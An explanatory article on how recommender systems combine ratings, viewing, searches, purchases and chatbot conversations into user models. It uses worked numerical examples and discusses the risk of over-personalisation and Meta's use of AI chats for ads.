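# Recommender Systems That Combine Many Data Sources, and the Risk of Over-Personalisation

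## How recommender systems work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a larger collection, such as films, songs, news stories, products or posts. These systems fill the home screens of shops and streaming services, order the feeds of social networks and, increasingly, shape what AI assistants suggest. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (Raza, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 1979, when Elaine Rich designed a program that suggested books by sorting readers into "stereotypes".

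Recommender systems work from signals, which are recorded facts that serve as evidence of what a person wants. Explicit feedback is a judgement someone gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback comes from behaviour, such as the time someone spends watching a video. The system uses these signals to build a user model, an internal description of the person in numbers or text. Newer systems combine clicks, searches, purchases, conversations, emails and photos in one model, in the hope of serving people better. The worry is over-personalisation, which means using personal information beyond what serves the person, either by narrowing what they see or by applying the information where it does not belong.

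### Content-based and collaborative filtering

Content-based filtering matches descriptions of items to a description of the person. The internet radio service Pandora is a well-known example. A trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so the service can find songs similar to the ones a listener already likes. Producing the descriptions is expensive, and some qualities cannot be described at all.

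Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from a record of what many people liked, without needing descriptions of the items. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes an early version built for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5. To predict how a reader called Ken would score a new article, the program measured how closely his past ratings correlated with each other reader's, then used those correlations to weight their ratings of the new article. In the paper's example, Meg, who had always agreed with Ken, rated the article highly, and Lee, who tended to disagree with him, rated it low. Both ratings raised Ken's predicted score, because a low rating from someone who tends to disagree with Ken suggests that he will like the article.

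### Matrix factorisation, with three people and four films

Comparing every person with every other is slow, and two people may have rated few of the same items. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the method that displaced these comparisons in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Each person and each film gets an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that similar films lie close together. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same place in the other, then adding the results.

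In this invented example the embeddings stand in brackets, and one rating is missing.

| | Courtroom drama (2, 0) | Farce (0, 2) | Tragicomedy (2, 1) | Satire (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 4 | ? |
| Carla (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The calculation for Ana's rating of the tragicomedy gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, which matches her actual rating, and it also reproduces the other ten known ratings. For Ben's missing rating of the satire, it gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Averaging Ana's 4 and Carla's 3 would have given 3.5, and the system might not have recommended the film to Ben.

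Training starts with arbitrary numbers for the embeddings and corrects them one known rating at a time. Suppose Ben starts at (1, 1) and the farce at (0, 2). The predicted rating is 2 and the true one is 4, so the error is 2. Training then adds to each embedding a small multiple of the other, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, Ben moves to (1, 1.4) and the farce to (0.2, 2.2), and the prediction rises to 3.28. Repeating this over all the known ratings many times reduces the sum of squared errors. Koren and colleagues add a penalty on large embeddings, which discourages the model from fitting quirks in the known ratings that will not recur in new ones.

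The calculation uses no labels for these numbers, though a person looking at the table might call the first seriousness and the second humour. Real systems of this kind used 20 to 100 numbers per item, some with no meaning that anyone could name. They also separated a user's particular tastes from general tendencies, such as how highly a film is rated overall and how generously the user rates films. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, then the starting estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9, which the system then adjusts for his particular tastes.

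### Cold start, and the first reason to gather more data

If Ben had not rated any films, the penalty would pull his embedding to (0, 0). Every dot product would then be zero, leaving only the general averages, so the system would recommend whatever is popular. A film that nobody has rated poses a similar difficulty, and engineers call this the cold-start problem. The GroupLens servers made no prediction for an article without ratings, and the four people who tried an early version noticed a delay before the scores became useful.

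Descriptions help with new items because a content-based system can use them to represent a film on the day it appears. For new people, Koren and colleagues recommend using further sources of data. Each item that a person has browsed or bought has its own embedding, as does each known attribute, such as age group, postcode or income level. The system adds these to the embedding it has derived from the person's ratings, so it can represent a newcomer who has rated nothing but has looked at two farces.

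The system converts purchases, page views and postcodes into numbers of the same kind, and the arithmetic doesn't limit how many more sources an engineer can add. The cold-start argument for adding sources is strongest for new users and weakens as their history on the service grows.

Over three decades, the data used by recommender systems have changed at least as much as the methods. In the 1990s, systems such as GroupLens asked users for ratings. GroupLens also recorded how long people spent on each article, but did not use those times to make predictions. Later systems used logs of behaviour. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky worked from purchases, viewing habits and browsing, which can be recorded without any effort from the user, and noted that such records contain little evidence of dislike. Behavioural logs are now often the main input.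 For example, the social network X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts largely from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. Most recently, systems have combined records from different services, so that a search on one service can change the recommendations on another.

### Retrieval and ranking

A shop with a billion products cannot run an elaborate model on each of them while a page loads. Large recommenders therefore work in two stages. Retrieval uses little computation to find a manageable set of candidates, and ranking then orders them more carefully. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described YouTube's system this way, and the division is still in use. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from engineers at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, describes retrieval that picks thousands of candidates from a billion-scale catalogue, a light first ranking that cuts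 them to hundreds, and a final ranking that sets the order. The whole process takes a few hundred milliseconds. Some newer designs replace these stages with a single model that generates recommendations directly.

X (2026) has published code and documentation for its "For You" feed that show the two stages clearly. For posts from accounts that a user does not follow, one neural network turns the user's history into an embedding and another does the same for every post. Retrieval selects the posts whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the user's, the same operation that matched Ben with the satire. The ranking stage then uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to evaluate these posts along with recent ones from accounts the user follows. Ranking can only reorder the posts that retrieval has found, so it cannot restore a subject that retrieval missed entirely.

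X's ranker also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so ten near-identical posts could all score well. The feed's variety therefore depends on a separate, later step that lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors.

### Objectives and weighted scores

An optimisation objective is the quantity that designers set a system to maximise or minimise. In the film example, it was the squared error on ratings plus the penalty. A blog summary of the 2016 paper *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* explains that YouTube's ranker predicted expected watch time, and that its training data included the time a user spent on each video they had clicked.

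Feeds usually combine several predictions. X's ranker estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a block and a report. The score of a post is then

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

and so on through the list. Actions such as liking and sharing have positive weights; blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

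The weights given to likes, reposts and replies can determine which post ranks higher. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a file in the code that Twitter released in 2023 made a like worth half a repost and a reply worth 27 reposts. With these weights, a hypothetical post with a 30% chance of a like from a given user, a 4% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.027 = 0.217. A second post with chances of 10%, 2% and 1% would score 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.34. The second post would rank higher even though the user is three times as likely to like the first. Lowering the weight of a reply from 27 to 5 would reverse the order without any change in the user.

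More data about a person can improve the probabilities, but the company chooses the weights, and platforms revise them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out. ByteDance's system separates the two unusually clearly. Its retrieval model predicts the kind of interaction, including whether the user will buy, how much they will spend and how new the product category is to them. Staff can then tilt retrieval towards a chosen business goal by changing one setting, without retraining the model.

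### Hit rates, NDCG and A/B tests

Developers usually test a new recommender offline first, on old logs. They hide an item that each user chose, then check whether the system includes it in a list of K recommendations. The hit rate at K is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the list. A second measure, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also gives more credit when the hidden item is nearer the top. In its usual form, a hidden item earns 1 point in first place, 0.5 in third and about 0.29 in tenth, and dividing by the total for a perfect ordering puts the result between 0 and 1. *TGR-EvoDAG* (2026), a paper on recommendation at the Chinese company Tencent, notes that neither measure can detect when a list as a whole has become too concentrated.

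The online method is the A/B test, which randomly gives some users a changed system and compares them with the rest. ByteDance used both methods and found that the hit rate at 10 for its retrieval stage rose from 0.31 to 0.41 offline, while the value of goods sold rose by 9.74% in the A/B test.

Offline results can mislead even about preference, because a log records only what people chose from the items an earlier system showed them. Resnick and colleagues noted in 1994 that, with different predictions, readers might have opened other articles and liked those. To measure the effect, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked dozens of models twice, once by the ordinary offline method and once against much fuller records of what people wanted or watched. They compared the rankings on a scale from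 −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). For films, with "very interested" as the standard and lists of ten, the best agreement was 0.29, and the model that ranked first on the fuller records came 40th in that same offline test. For short videos, every comparison was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59.

The video result probably overstates the problem, because the researchers had to treat watch time as a rating and could not split the data by date. The film result is based on the judgements of only 51 people. Still, a higher offline score is weak evidence that people prefer the new system.

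Even a perfect prediction can be useless, or worse. A grocery site that recommends milk to someone who buys it every week will be right every time and change nothing. A correct prediction that someone will watch a fourth episode at one in the morning counts as a success whether or not the viewer is glad of it the next day. The bar for success can also be low. In *UGR* (2026), a paper on e-commerce recommendation, one of the offline measures counts an item as a success if the shopper clicked on it or looked at it for more than three seconds.

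An A/B test can show whether recommending the milk led to extra sales. If shoppers would have bought it anyway, the two groups buy the same amount and the test finds no effect. This is an advantage, and *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that researchers generally regard online tests as the most realistic kind. But the test compares the groups only on outcomes the company has chosen to record, typically engagement (such as clicks and time spent), purchases or revenue. It doesn't show whether the viewer was glad to have watched the fourth episode unless somebody asks, and a purchase the buyer later regrets adds just as much to the value of goods sold as any other.

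## What clicks, skips, words and ratings reveal about preference

An A/B test can record that someone watched a fourth episode at one in the morning. Whether the viewer preferred to watch it depends on which of at least four relevant meanings of "preferred" is used.

### Four senses of preference

A preference can be what a person chooses, what they say they want, what they enjoy afterwards, or what they endorse on reflection. A viewer might say at nine in the evening that they want one episode and an early night, then choose another episode over sleep. Whether they enjoy it is unknown until the episode is over, and what they endorse depends on how they would like to spend their evenings when they think about it.

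Clicks, skips, words and ratings usually agree well enough for recommendations to be useful. When they disagree, there is no general rule for which one is right. People can be glad to have watched a harrowing documentary that they did not enjoy at all. Stated wishes are also not always more sincere than choices, since someone may put foreign-language films on a list mainly because they like to think of themselves as someone who watches them.

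Most signals are evidence of only some of these senses of preference. Clicks, viewing and purchases record what people choose. Searches and requests show what they want, often only for the next few minutes. A rating after a film is evidence of enjoyment. Ordinary use gives almost no evidence of what people prefer on reflection, so a service has to ask them.

### Ratings, surveys, likes and hides

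Ratings are informative but scarce. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can infer people's interests from records of their activity. In one of its datasets, made up of Amazon music reviews, 87.3% of the reviewers had written only one review. Ratings can also mix enjoyment with admiration, since someone may give five stars to a film they respect but never want to see again.

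A survey can ask about any of the four senses, including reflection, but few people answer surveys, and those who do may forget things or try to look good. Fostiropoulos and colleagues at Meta had answers from 593 users who named their own interests, and had eight language models infer interests from users' activity. For DeepSeek-R1, the most precise model, 62% of the inferred interests matched ones that users had named, and it found 60% of the named interests.

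Some of that mismatch comes from the models, because all eight were older models with downloadable weights and they often miscounted the evidence. Some may come from the survey, since hardly anyone can list everything they like. The rest would be a real gap between what people watch and what they say interests them, but the comparison cannot show how large it is.

Likes and hides take a single tap, so services collect many more of them than ratings. A like may show enjoyment, agreement or friendliness towards the person who posted. A hide is among the clearest signs of dislike, but it is uncertain what the user dislikes. They may object to the post, its author or its subject, or may have already seen the post several times.

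### Watch time and skips

Fostiropoulos and colleagues further divide explicit and implicit signals into positive and negative ones. A like is an explicit positive signal, and a low star rating is an explicit negative one. A long view is an implicit positive signal, and a skip (a quick swipe to the next video) is an implicit negative one.

The boundary between explicit and implicit feedback is partly a matter of convention. One study counted clicks as explicit, although clicking on an item opens it without rating it. For one outside dataset, the study even labelled a video as an explicit positive if someone had watched more than 90% of it.

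*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of AI assistants built from activity on a global short-video service, but its users are synthetic. The researchers grouped at least ten real people who shared the same ten clusters of interests, pooled 30 days of their activity, shuffled it and drew each synthetic user's history from the pool. They report that about 5% of all signals were explicit and the rest implicit. In their sample of 200 users and more than a million events, nearly 63.8% of events were skips. Users averaged more than 4,000 events over the 30 days, and even 4,000 would mean about 85 skips and perhaps seven explicit signals a day.

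The two papers differ on which implicit signal is more common. Fostiropoulos and colleagues rank long views first and skips second, the reverse of what the 63.8% figure implies. They also filtered out people with little activity and deliberately oversampled events, so the percentages describe these datasets and may not hold for Instagram or any other app. In both papers, explicit signals are by far the rarest.

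Watch time is plentiful and is fair evidence that something held a person's attention, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted it. The next video may have started automatically, or the viewer may have put the phone down while it was playing.

Skips are even harder to interpret. A person may skip a video because they dislike it, because they are busy or because they have seen enough of that subject today. Someone who swipes past several cooking videos may still save every recipe for bread. Jiang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a single skip. If many similar skips occur within a short period, however, they record the pattern in the user's profile as an explicit dislike. This is a reasonable guess, but the profile then presents the dislike as something the person stated, when it was only inferred.

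Both groups require repeated evidence before they accept an interest. Fostiropoulos and colleagues require two explicit signals, three long views, or one explicit signal and two long views, and they drop the interest after too many skips or dislikes. Jiang and colleagues give an explicit signal one point and an implicit one half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit signals or 50 from implicit ones, so an interest based on viewing alone takes 100 views. The two sets of thresholds have different purposes, and Jiang and colleagues say they found theirs by experiment on this dataset. Still, the gap between three views and 100 is large, and viewing records alone don't establish how many views indicate an interest.

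### Searches, purchases, location and social ties

The GISTBench records contain only reactions to videos, so they cannot show how common records of searches, purchases, locations or friendships are compared with reactions. People search and buy far less often than they scroll.

When people search, they describe what they want in their own words, so a search is more precise evidence of preference than viewing an item. But the search may be for a passing task or for somebody else. Someone who searches for a cot may be choosing a present, and will have no use for more cots after buying one.

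A purchase is strong evidence of a choice because it costs money, but the buyer may never use the item or may give it away. Other businesses already sent Meta information about what people bought or did on their sites, which Meta used to choose ads. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) describes how the company now also uses this information to choose posts for people's feeds and personalise its AI's answers, starting in July 2026 in the United States and a number of other countries. In Meta's example, someone who has bought a tent sees more short videos about camping. That is a sensible guess about their interests unless the tent was a gift. People can refuse this use through a setting, but Meta has withdrawn an older setting that let them disconnect such records from their accounts.

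Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists location and social connections among the data Meta uses for personalisation, alongside purchases and the time people spend on its services. With permission, a phone can report its location all day without its owner doing anything. This location data is good evidence of where somebody lives and works, but poorer evidence of why they go anywhere. For example, someone whose phone is at a hospital every weekday may be a patient, a nurse or a visitor.

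Friends often share interests, so a list of friends can ease the cold-start problem for new users. But people also follow cousins and colleagues out of courtesy, so a recommender that treats every connection as a sign of shared taste will suggest many things that interest those connections but not the user.

### What a finished video about an illness shows

An accurate viewing record can still be misread, because watch time cannot reliably distinguish between people's reasons for watching. Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that people finish videos because they enjoy them, because they are frightened or because they want to check whether a claim is true. In one example, a friend is having tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read and watch everything you can find about it. The results are reassuring and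 you stop thinking about the subject, but your feed may go on showing it to you.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much a signal can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service shows a video about an illness to 1,000 people, each with one of three reasons to care about it: a lasting interest in medicine, fear for their own health, or a sick friend. In each of the first two groups, 60% finish the video, compared with 90% of those with a sick friend. Some of the people who finish then search for ways to support a friend during treatment: 1% of those with a lasting interest in medicine, 5% of those who fear for their own health and 20% of those with a sick friend.

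| Reason (invented numbers) | Shown the video | Finished it | Finished it and made the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting interest in medicine | 500 | 300 | 3 |
| Fear for their own health | 300 | 180 | 9 |
| A friend's illness | 200 | 180 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 48 |

Before the video, the chance that a given person had a sick friend was 20%. Among the 660 people who finished it, 180 (27%) have a sick friend. Lasting interest is still the most likely explanation, at 45%, so a system that had to pick one reason would pick the wrong one for anyone in Trattner's position. But among the 48 people who made the search, 36 (75%) have a sick friend and only 6% have a lasting interest.

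The same result follows from odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if a friend is ill ÷ chance of the signal if the interest is lasting)

After the video, the odds that the reason is a friend's illness rather than a lasting interest are 180 to 300, or 0.6. Someone with a sick friend is 20 times as likely to make the search as someone with a lasting interest, so the odds rise to 12 to 1, which matches the 36 and 3 in the table. A signal is more useful when people with different reasons produce it at more different rates, so the search is more useful than finishing the video, which had a ratio of only 1.5.

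A service can follow a stated wish without working out the reason for it. Suppose that, instead of searching, some of the 660 people ask the service to stop showing them the subject. They include 2% of those with a lasting interest (6 people) and 20% of each of the other two groups (36 people each). Fear and a friend's illness are still equally likely explanations for a request, at 46% each, but the service can stop showing the subject in either case.

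A second source does not always help. Suppose a television app and a phone app both log the same viewing of the video. If the system treats the two entries as separate evidence, it applies the 60%, 60% and 90% twice, and the estimated chance of a sick friend rises from 27% to 36%. The correct figure is still 27%, because the second entry adds no new information. A second signal helps only if, given what the system already has, it is more likely under one explanation than under another. A duplicate does not meet this condition because it is certain under every explanation.

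A search by someone else in the household can be just as uninformative. If a flatmate made it on a shared account for reasons unrelated to the viewer, the chance again stays at 27%. Often the system cannot tell who searched. If, given the search, the viewer and the flatmate are equally likely to have made it, the right estimate is the average of 75% and 27%, or about 51%. A system that assumes one person per account will overestimate the chance at 75%.

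### Written text and conversations with chatbots

People can give their reasons most easily in text. A message that says "I'm reading about this because a friend is ill" explains why someone is interested, which watch time cannot do. Posts and comments are uncommon, though, and people write them for an audience. Jiang and colleagues designed their simulated users to vary how much they disclosed and self-censored from app to app, depending on who was likely to read what they wrote.

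People may be franker with a chatbot because their friends aren't watching. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, attributed this frankness to an "illusion of privacy", since the words go to a company (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*). Chats can also mislead about people's preferences, because people ask questions on behalf of their parents, get help with homework and make up stories.

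These conversations also fall between explicit and implicit feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about hiking boots has explicitly expressed a want, but the question is only implicit feedback on recommendations because they haven't asked for their feed to change.

The largest documented use of this signal is Meta's. Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to choose content and ads on its platforms. It began notifying users on 7 October 2025, and the change took effect on 16 December. In the company's example, a person who chats about hiking may see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta said that more than a billion people a month use its assistant across all its apps.

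Meta said that the change applied in "most regions" but did not name the exceptions. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, identified them as the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union, "at least initially", and added that Meta would not use conversations from before 16 December. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), a guide dated 6 December 2026, lists the same three exceptions almost a year after the change took effect.

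Where the policy applies, users cannot opt out. They can adjust their ad and feed preferences, but Roytburg reported that the only way to keep chats from influencing ads was not to use Meta AI, and Zoltan still lists no way to turn this off. WhatsApp is a partial exception, because Meta does not use AI chats there to personalise a user's other Meta accounts if the accounts are not linked.

Meta also says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. Its announcement includes no such exclusion for posts and videos. Under its privacy policy, when people choose to provide specially protected information, Meta uses it to personalise its products, "but not to show you ads". On that wording, a person who tells the chatbot about a friend's medical tests should not get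 ads for treatments as a result, but might well get more videos about the illness.

Meta's use of AI chats for personalisation affects only people who use Meta AI, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025). But the data that Meta's privacy policy lists for personalisation includes information that "you or others" exchange with the company's AI. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook also records what other people tell the AI about a user. A friend who asks Meta AI how to help you through treatment may therefore have disclosed your illness to Meta, even if you have never used the chatbot. It is unclear from the policy whether such a remark can change your own feed.

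## Combining many kinds of data into one user model

In the illness example, the search for ways to support a friend was useful only because one system had both the search and the viewing record. Large companies often keep these records separate, training one model on the feed's log and another on the search log. As a result, someone who has typed exactly what they need into the search box may return to a feed that doesn't reflect it.

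Engineers have joined these records in several ways. Some merge every event into a single sequence and feed it to one model. Meta trains many specialist models and feeds all their outputs to the same ranker. Others use a language model, which can write a profile of a person in words or look up the person's records when the person asks a question.

### One merged sequence

*Cross-Scenario Unified Modeling of User Interests at Billion Scale* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes how Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform known in English as RedNote, combined its feed, search and advertising logs in a system named RED-Rec. For each event, the system records the item, the action, the time, and whether it happened in the home feed, on the search page or in an advertisement. For example, an event might record that a user saved a post about hospital visits from the search page at nine on a Tuesday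 evening.

A language model turns each item's title, tags, description and any text in its pictures into an embedding, which avoids the cold-start problem for new posts. The system then has to choose which of a person's events to use, because the model reads only 128 in its standard setting. Using the latest 128 can miss most of a person's searches. If someone had 4,000 feed events and 40 searches last month, spread evenly, the latest 128 events would include about one search.

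RED-Rec avoids this by reserving a quota for each place. It takes the most recent events from the feed, search and advertising, up to each quota, and puts them in chronological order. It also gives the model the age of each event so that it can discount older ones. Because the quotas limit the number of events and not their age, the sequence for someone who rarely searches may still include a search from two months ago.

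A single embedding describes someone with two unrelated tastes poorly. On the film map, a person who likes only the courtroom drama at (2, 0) and the farce at (0, 2) has an average embedding of (1, 1), which is closer in direction to the tragicomedy and the satire than to either film they like. RED-Rec therefore gives each person several embeddings, called interest vectors, with three for each place. During training, it groups the next few items the person chose by similarity, finds the best overall pairing of groups with vectors, and corrects each vector using only its own group. One vector can then specialise in cooking and another in climbing. With feed data alone, using several vectors instead of one raised the hit rate at 10 from 1.85% to 2.31%.

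The correction uses a contrastive loss. This is a penalty that shrinks as a person's vector turns towards the item they chose next and away from other items. It measures direction by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the length of each, if we draw them as arrows. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. For one choice, the loss is

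loss = −log [ exp(τ × cos(u, v)) ÷ ( exp(τ × cos(u, v)) + Σ exp(τ × cos(u, n)) ) ]

Here u is the person's vector, v is the item they chose next, and the sum Σ runs over the other items, n. The number τ, which training also adjusts, sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in direction. Each item gets a score that grows with its similarity to the person, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen item's share of the total score.

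Suppose Ben, at (1, 2), next watches the satire, also at (1, 2). The other items are the courtroom drama and the farce, and τ is 5. Ben's cosines with the satire, the drama and the farce are 1, 0.45 and 0.89, so their scores are about 148, 9 and 88. The satire's share of the total is 148/245, or 60%, and the loss is 0.50. If the system had placed Ben at (2, 1), where Ana is, the satire's share would have been 36% and the loss 1.02. Training would then have turned Ben's vector towards the satire's.

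The other items come from a sampling pool, and the person did not reject them. Ben gave the farce a 4 in the earlier table, but the loss still pushes him away from it. Such cases are rare in a catalogue of a billion posts. Even so, not choosing an item next is clearly weaker evidence of a person's taste than disliking it.

Xu and colleagues tested the quotas offline by predicting which advertisements people would choose next from a pool of about a million. A correct item reached the top ten in 2.10% of cases when they sorted all the events by time, and in 4.72% with the full method. Much simpler methods achieved most of this gain, including one the paper labels "naive combination", which reached 4.28%.

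RED-Rec scored 4.24% with advertising events alone, 4.36% with the feed added, and 4.72% with search added as well. The time-sorted version also had all three sources but did about half as well as the model with only advertising events, so adding data without merging it carefully made the results worse.

For the home feed, adding searches left the hit rate at 10 almost unchanged (2.31% without them, 2.26% with them), although the hit rate at 100 rose from 12.6% to 14.7%. Xu and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent at every list length, but their figures for the feed do not quite support this.

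The streaming service Tubi merges its records more completely. *TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns each viewer's history into a "user story", a single text of ordinary words and special symbols for titles, sessions and rows of the home page. The story includes how long the person watched, where they found the title, and every search, letter by letter, so typing "fog" is recorded as "f", "fo" and "fog". A small language model then continues the story. If the story ends with a search, the model predicts which title the viewer will pick from the results, and if it ends with a visit to the home page, it predicts a row or a title.

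Tubi's engineers removed parts of the story to see which ones mattered. In search, removing the breaks between sessions lowered the share of cases with the right title in the top eight from 56.7% to 54.1%. Removing the viewer's country, device and other personal attributes lowered it only to 56.4%, so these attributes added very little once the model had a record of what the viewer did.

Events from different parts of a business may not record the same details. A payment has an amount and a type of merchant, while an email records only whether it was opened or clicked. *SAGA* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this at PayPal by describing every event with the same six attributes, such as the product, the intention and the depth of the interaction. It feeds these to the model one at a time, so that the model can relate the merchant type in one event to the product in another. It also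 leaves out the identity of individual items, which keeps the vocabulary to 378 symbols but means the model can learn that someone made a purchase abroad without learning what they bought.

All of these systems need to know which events belong to the same person. A login usually shows this, except when people share an account, but matching events is much harder on the open web. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (Vernier, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model at the company Teads, where one person has several disconnected records from different browsers and devices. Teads has a browsing history only for people who have agreed to it. The model reads at most 16 events, and many requests arrive with no history. Companies whose users stay logged in can therefore build the deepest merged histories.

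### Many specialist models

In *Mosaic*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that different records suit different kinds of neural network, and that one general model has to divide its capacity among them. Meta's system therefore consists of four families of specialist models, each of which produces its own embeddings of the same user.

The memorisation models keep tables, hundreds of gigabytes in size, of particular facts such as which posts a person liked. A second family uses counters, such as an average of 12 likes a day over the past month, and finds combinations of them that predict behaviour. The sequence models process a person's history in order, so they can track a move from mixed martial arts to wrestling and then to jiu-jitsu. The last family, which Meta calls CoTrain, is trained alongside a copy of the ranker that will use its embeddings, which fits the model more closely to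 one product, such as notifications.

The sequence models also merge activity from several Meta platforms into one stream, sorted by time. This is close to the arrangement that did so badly at Xiaohongshu. It may do less harm at Meta, because its engineers tested sequences of up to 2,048 events and the counters separately record rare actions.

Each specialist has two parts during training. The user part reads only the person's data and compresses it into an embedding. A larger part adds data about posts and predicts what the person will do. After training, Meta discards the larger part and keeps the user part, whose embeddings go to the rankers as extra inputs. A ranker can therefore benefit from a very large model without running it.

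As the fleet grew, each new specialist added less, because models with similar data and similar goals tend to learn the same things. Meta's engineers responded partly by changing the goals. Suppose two people each like 10% of the posts they see and comment on 10%. One always comments on the posts she likes, and the other never does. Training a model on likes and comments as separate labels doesn't directly teach it to tell these people apart. Mosaic combines the labels into four classes: neither, like only, comment only and both. It does the same for other groups of two or three actions that tend to occur together, and sorts time spent into bands so that it can combine that too.

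The other response was a penalty for redundant embeddings:

penalty = average of cos(new embedding, existing embedding) over all existing embeddings

total loss = main loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. It starts at zero and rises during training, so the model learns its main task first. If an existing specialist places someone at (2, 1), a new specialist that places them at (4, 2) points in the same direction and gets the full penalty of 1. A new specialist that places them at (−1, 2) points at a right angle to the existing one and gets a penalty of 0.

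Zheng and colleagues say they aim for right angles, but their published formula favours even wider angles. An embedding at (−2, −1) would score −1, the best possible result, even though it is just the old embedding with the signs reversed and adds nothing new. The main loss and the large number of existing embeddings may prevent this in practice. Squaring each cosine would rule it out.

Zheng and colleagues report that, on one Meta product, the 20 counter embeddings reduced prediction error by 0.22%, the three CoTrain embeddings by 0.15%, the six sequence embeddings by 0.12% and the eight memorisation embeddings by 0.09%. These reductions add up to 0.58%, but they report that the whole fleet reduced error on that product by between 0.16% and 0.30%, depending on the action predicted. Overlap between the families would explain the gap, but it would also mean that the penalty has not removed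 that overlap.

Part of the argument for specialists over one general model is that teams can improve and release each specialist independently, and a fault in one does not spoil the rest. Zheng and colleagues also report that, in a prototype, a fleet of small models beat one large model with the same data and computing power. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on this result.

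### Generative recommenders and semantic codes

TubiFM is a generative recommender, which predicts what comes next in a person's history much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a sentence. Tubi has about 100,000 titles, so it can give each one its own symbol. YouTube has billions of videos and gains more every minute, so a vocabulary with one symbol per video would be unmanageable and always out of date.

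Semantic codes are a way around this because they describe new videos with existing symbols. A neural network first turns a video's content into an embedding. The coding system then finds the closest match in a table of 2,048 reference embeddings, subtracts it, matches the remainder against a second table, and so on. Each match adds a symbol to the code. The early symbols are broad and the later ones more exact, much as 37 can be split into 30 and a remainder of 7, so two videos about baking bread will probably begin with the same symbols.

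*TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses such codes to represent people as well as videos. The model reads a person's last few thousand views and 50 most recent searches, combined in chronological order. It can read both because it started as a language model and its vocabulary includes ordinary words as well as video codes. It then produces an embedding of the person and 40 short codes for kinds of video they may watch next. These codes use only the first four of eight levels, which is enough to indicate a subject but not a particular video. YouTube's existing rankers use both the embedding and the codes as inputs. The system had been running on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months when the paper appeared.

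Tubi's engineers tried semantic codes too and found no improvement in offline or live tests. The two results are compatible because codes help when a catalogue is huge and constantly changing, while Tubi's is smaller and more stable.

### Profiles in words

A language model can also describe a person in sentences, but it may write something plausible that the records do not support. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, a paper from Emory University and the Korean internet company Naver, try to prevent this by making the model list its evidence.

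The method first uses a language model to summarise each day's searches and clicks as "intent memories", so several searches about a tennis match become one memory. A second model then reads two weeks of these memories, sorts them into groups and writes a persona for each group. Each persona has a short label, a few sentences of description and a list of the memories it is based on. On data from a large Korean online service, the method reduced an average of 291 log entries per person to 84 memories and then to about five personas.

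The researchers had the second model draft several sets of personas for each user, then trained it to write drafts more like those that scored higher on cohesion, alignment and truthfulness. Cohesion is high when the memories in a group resemble one another more than they resemble memories outside it. Alignment measures how many of the listed memories support the label, and truthfulness measures whether the label and descriptions stay within the evidence. Another language model judged alignment and truthfulness.

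One of their examples shows the kind of error they had in mind. The untrained model produced the label "practical homemaker and household manager" from some searches about Costco, kitchenware, family meals and travel. After training, it dropped two of the seven memories and wrote "household shopper with frequent Costco use". The second label is duller but much easier to defend, because the first gives the person a role in life on the basis of some shopping.

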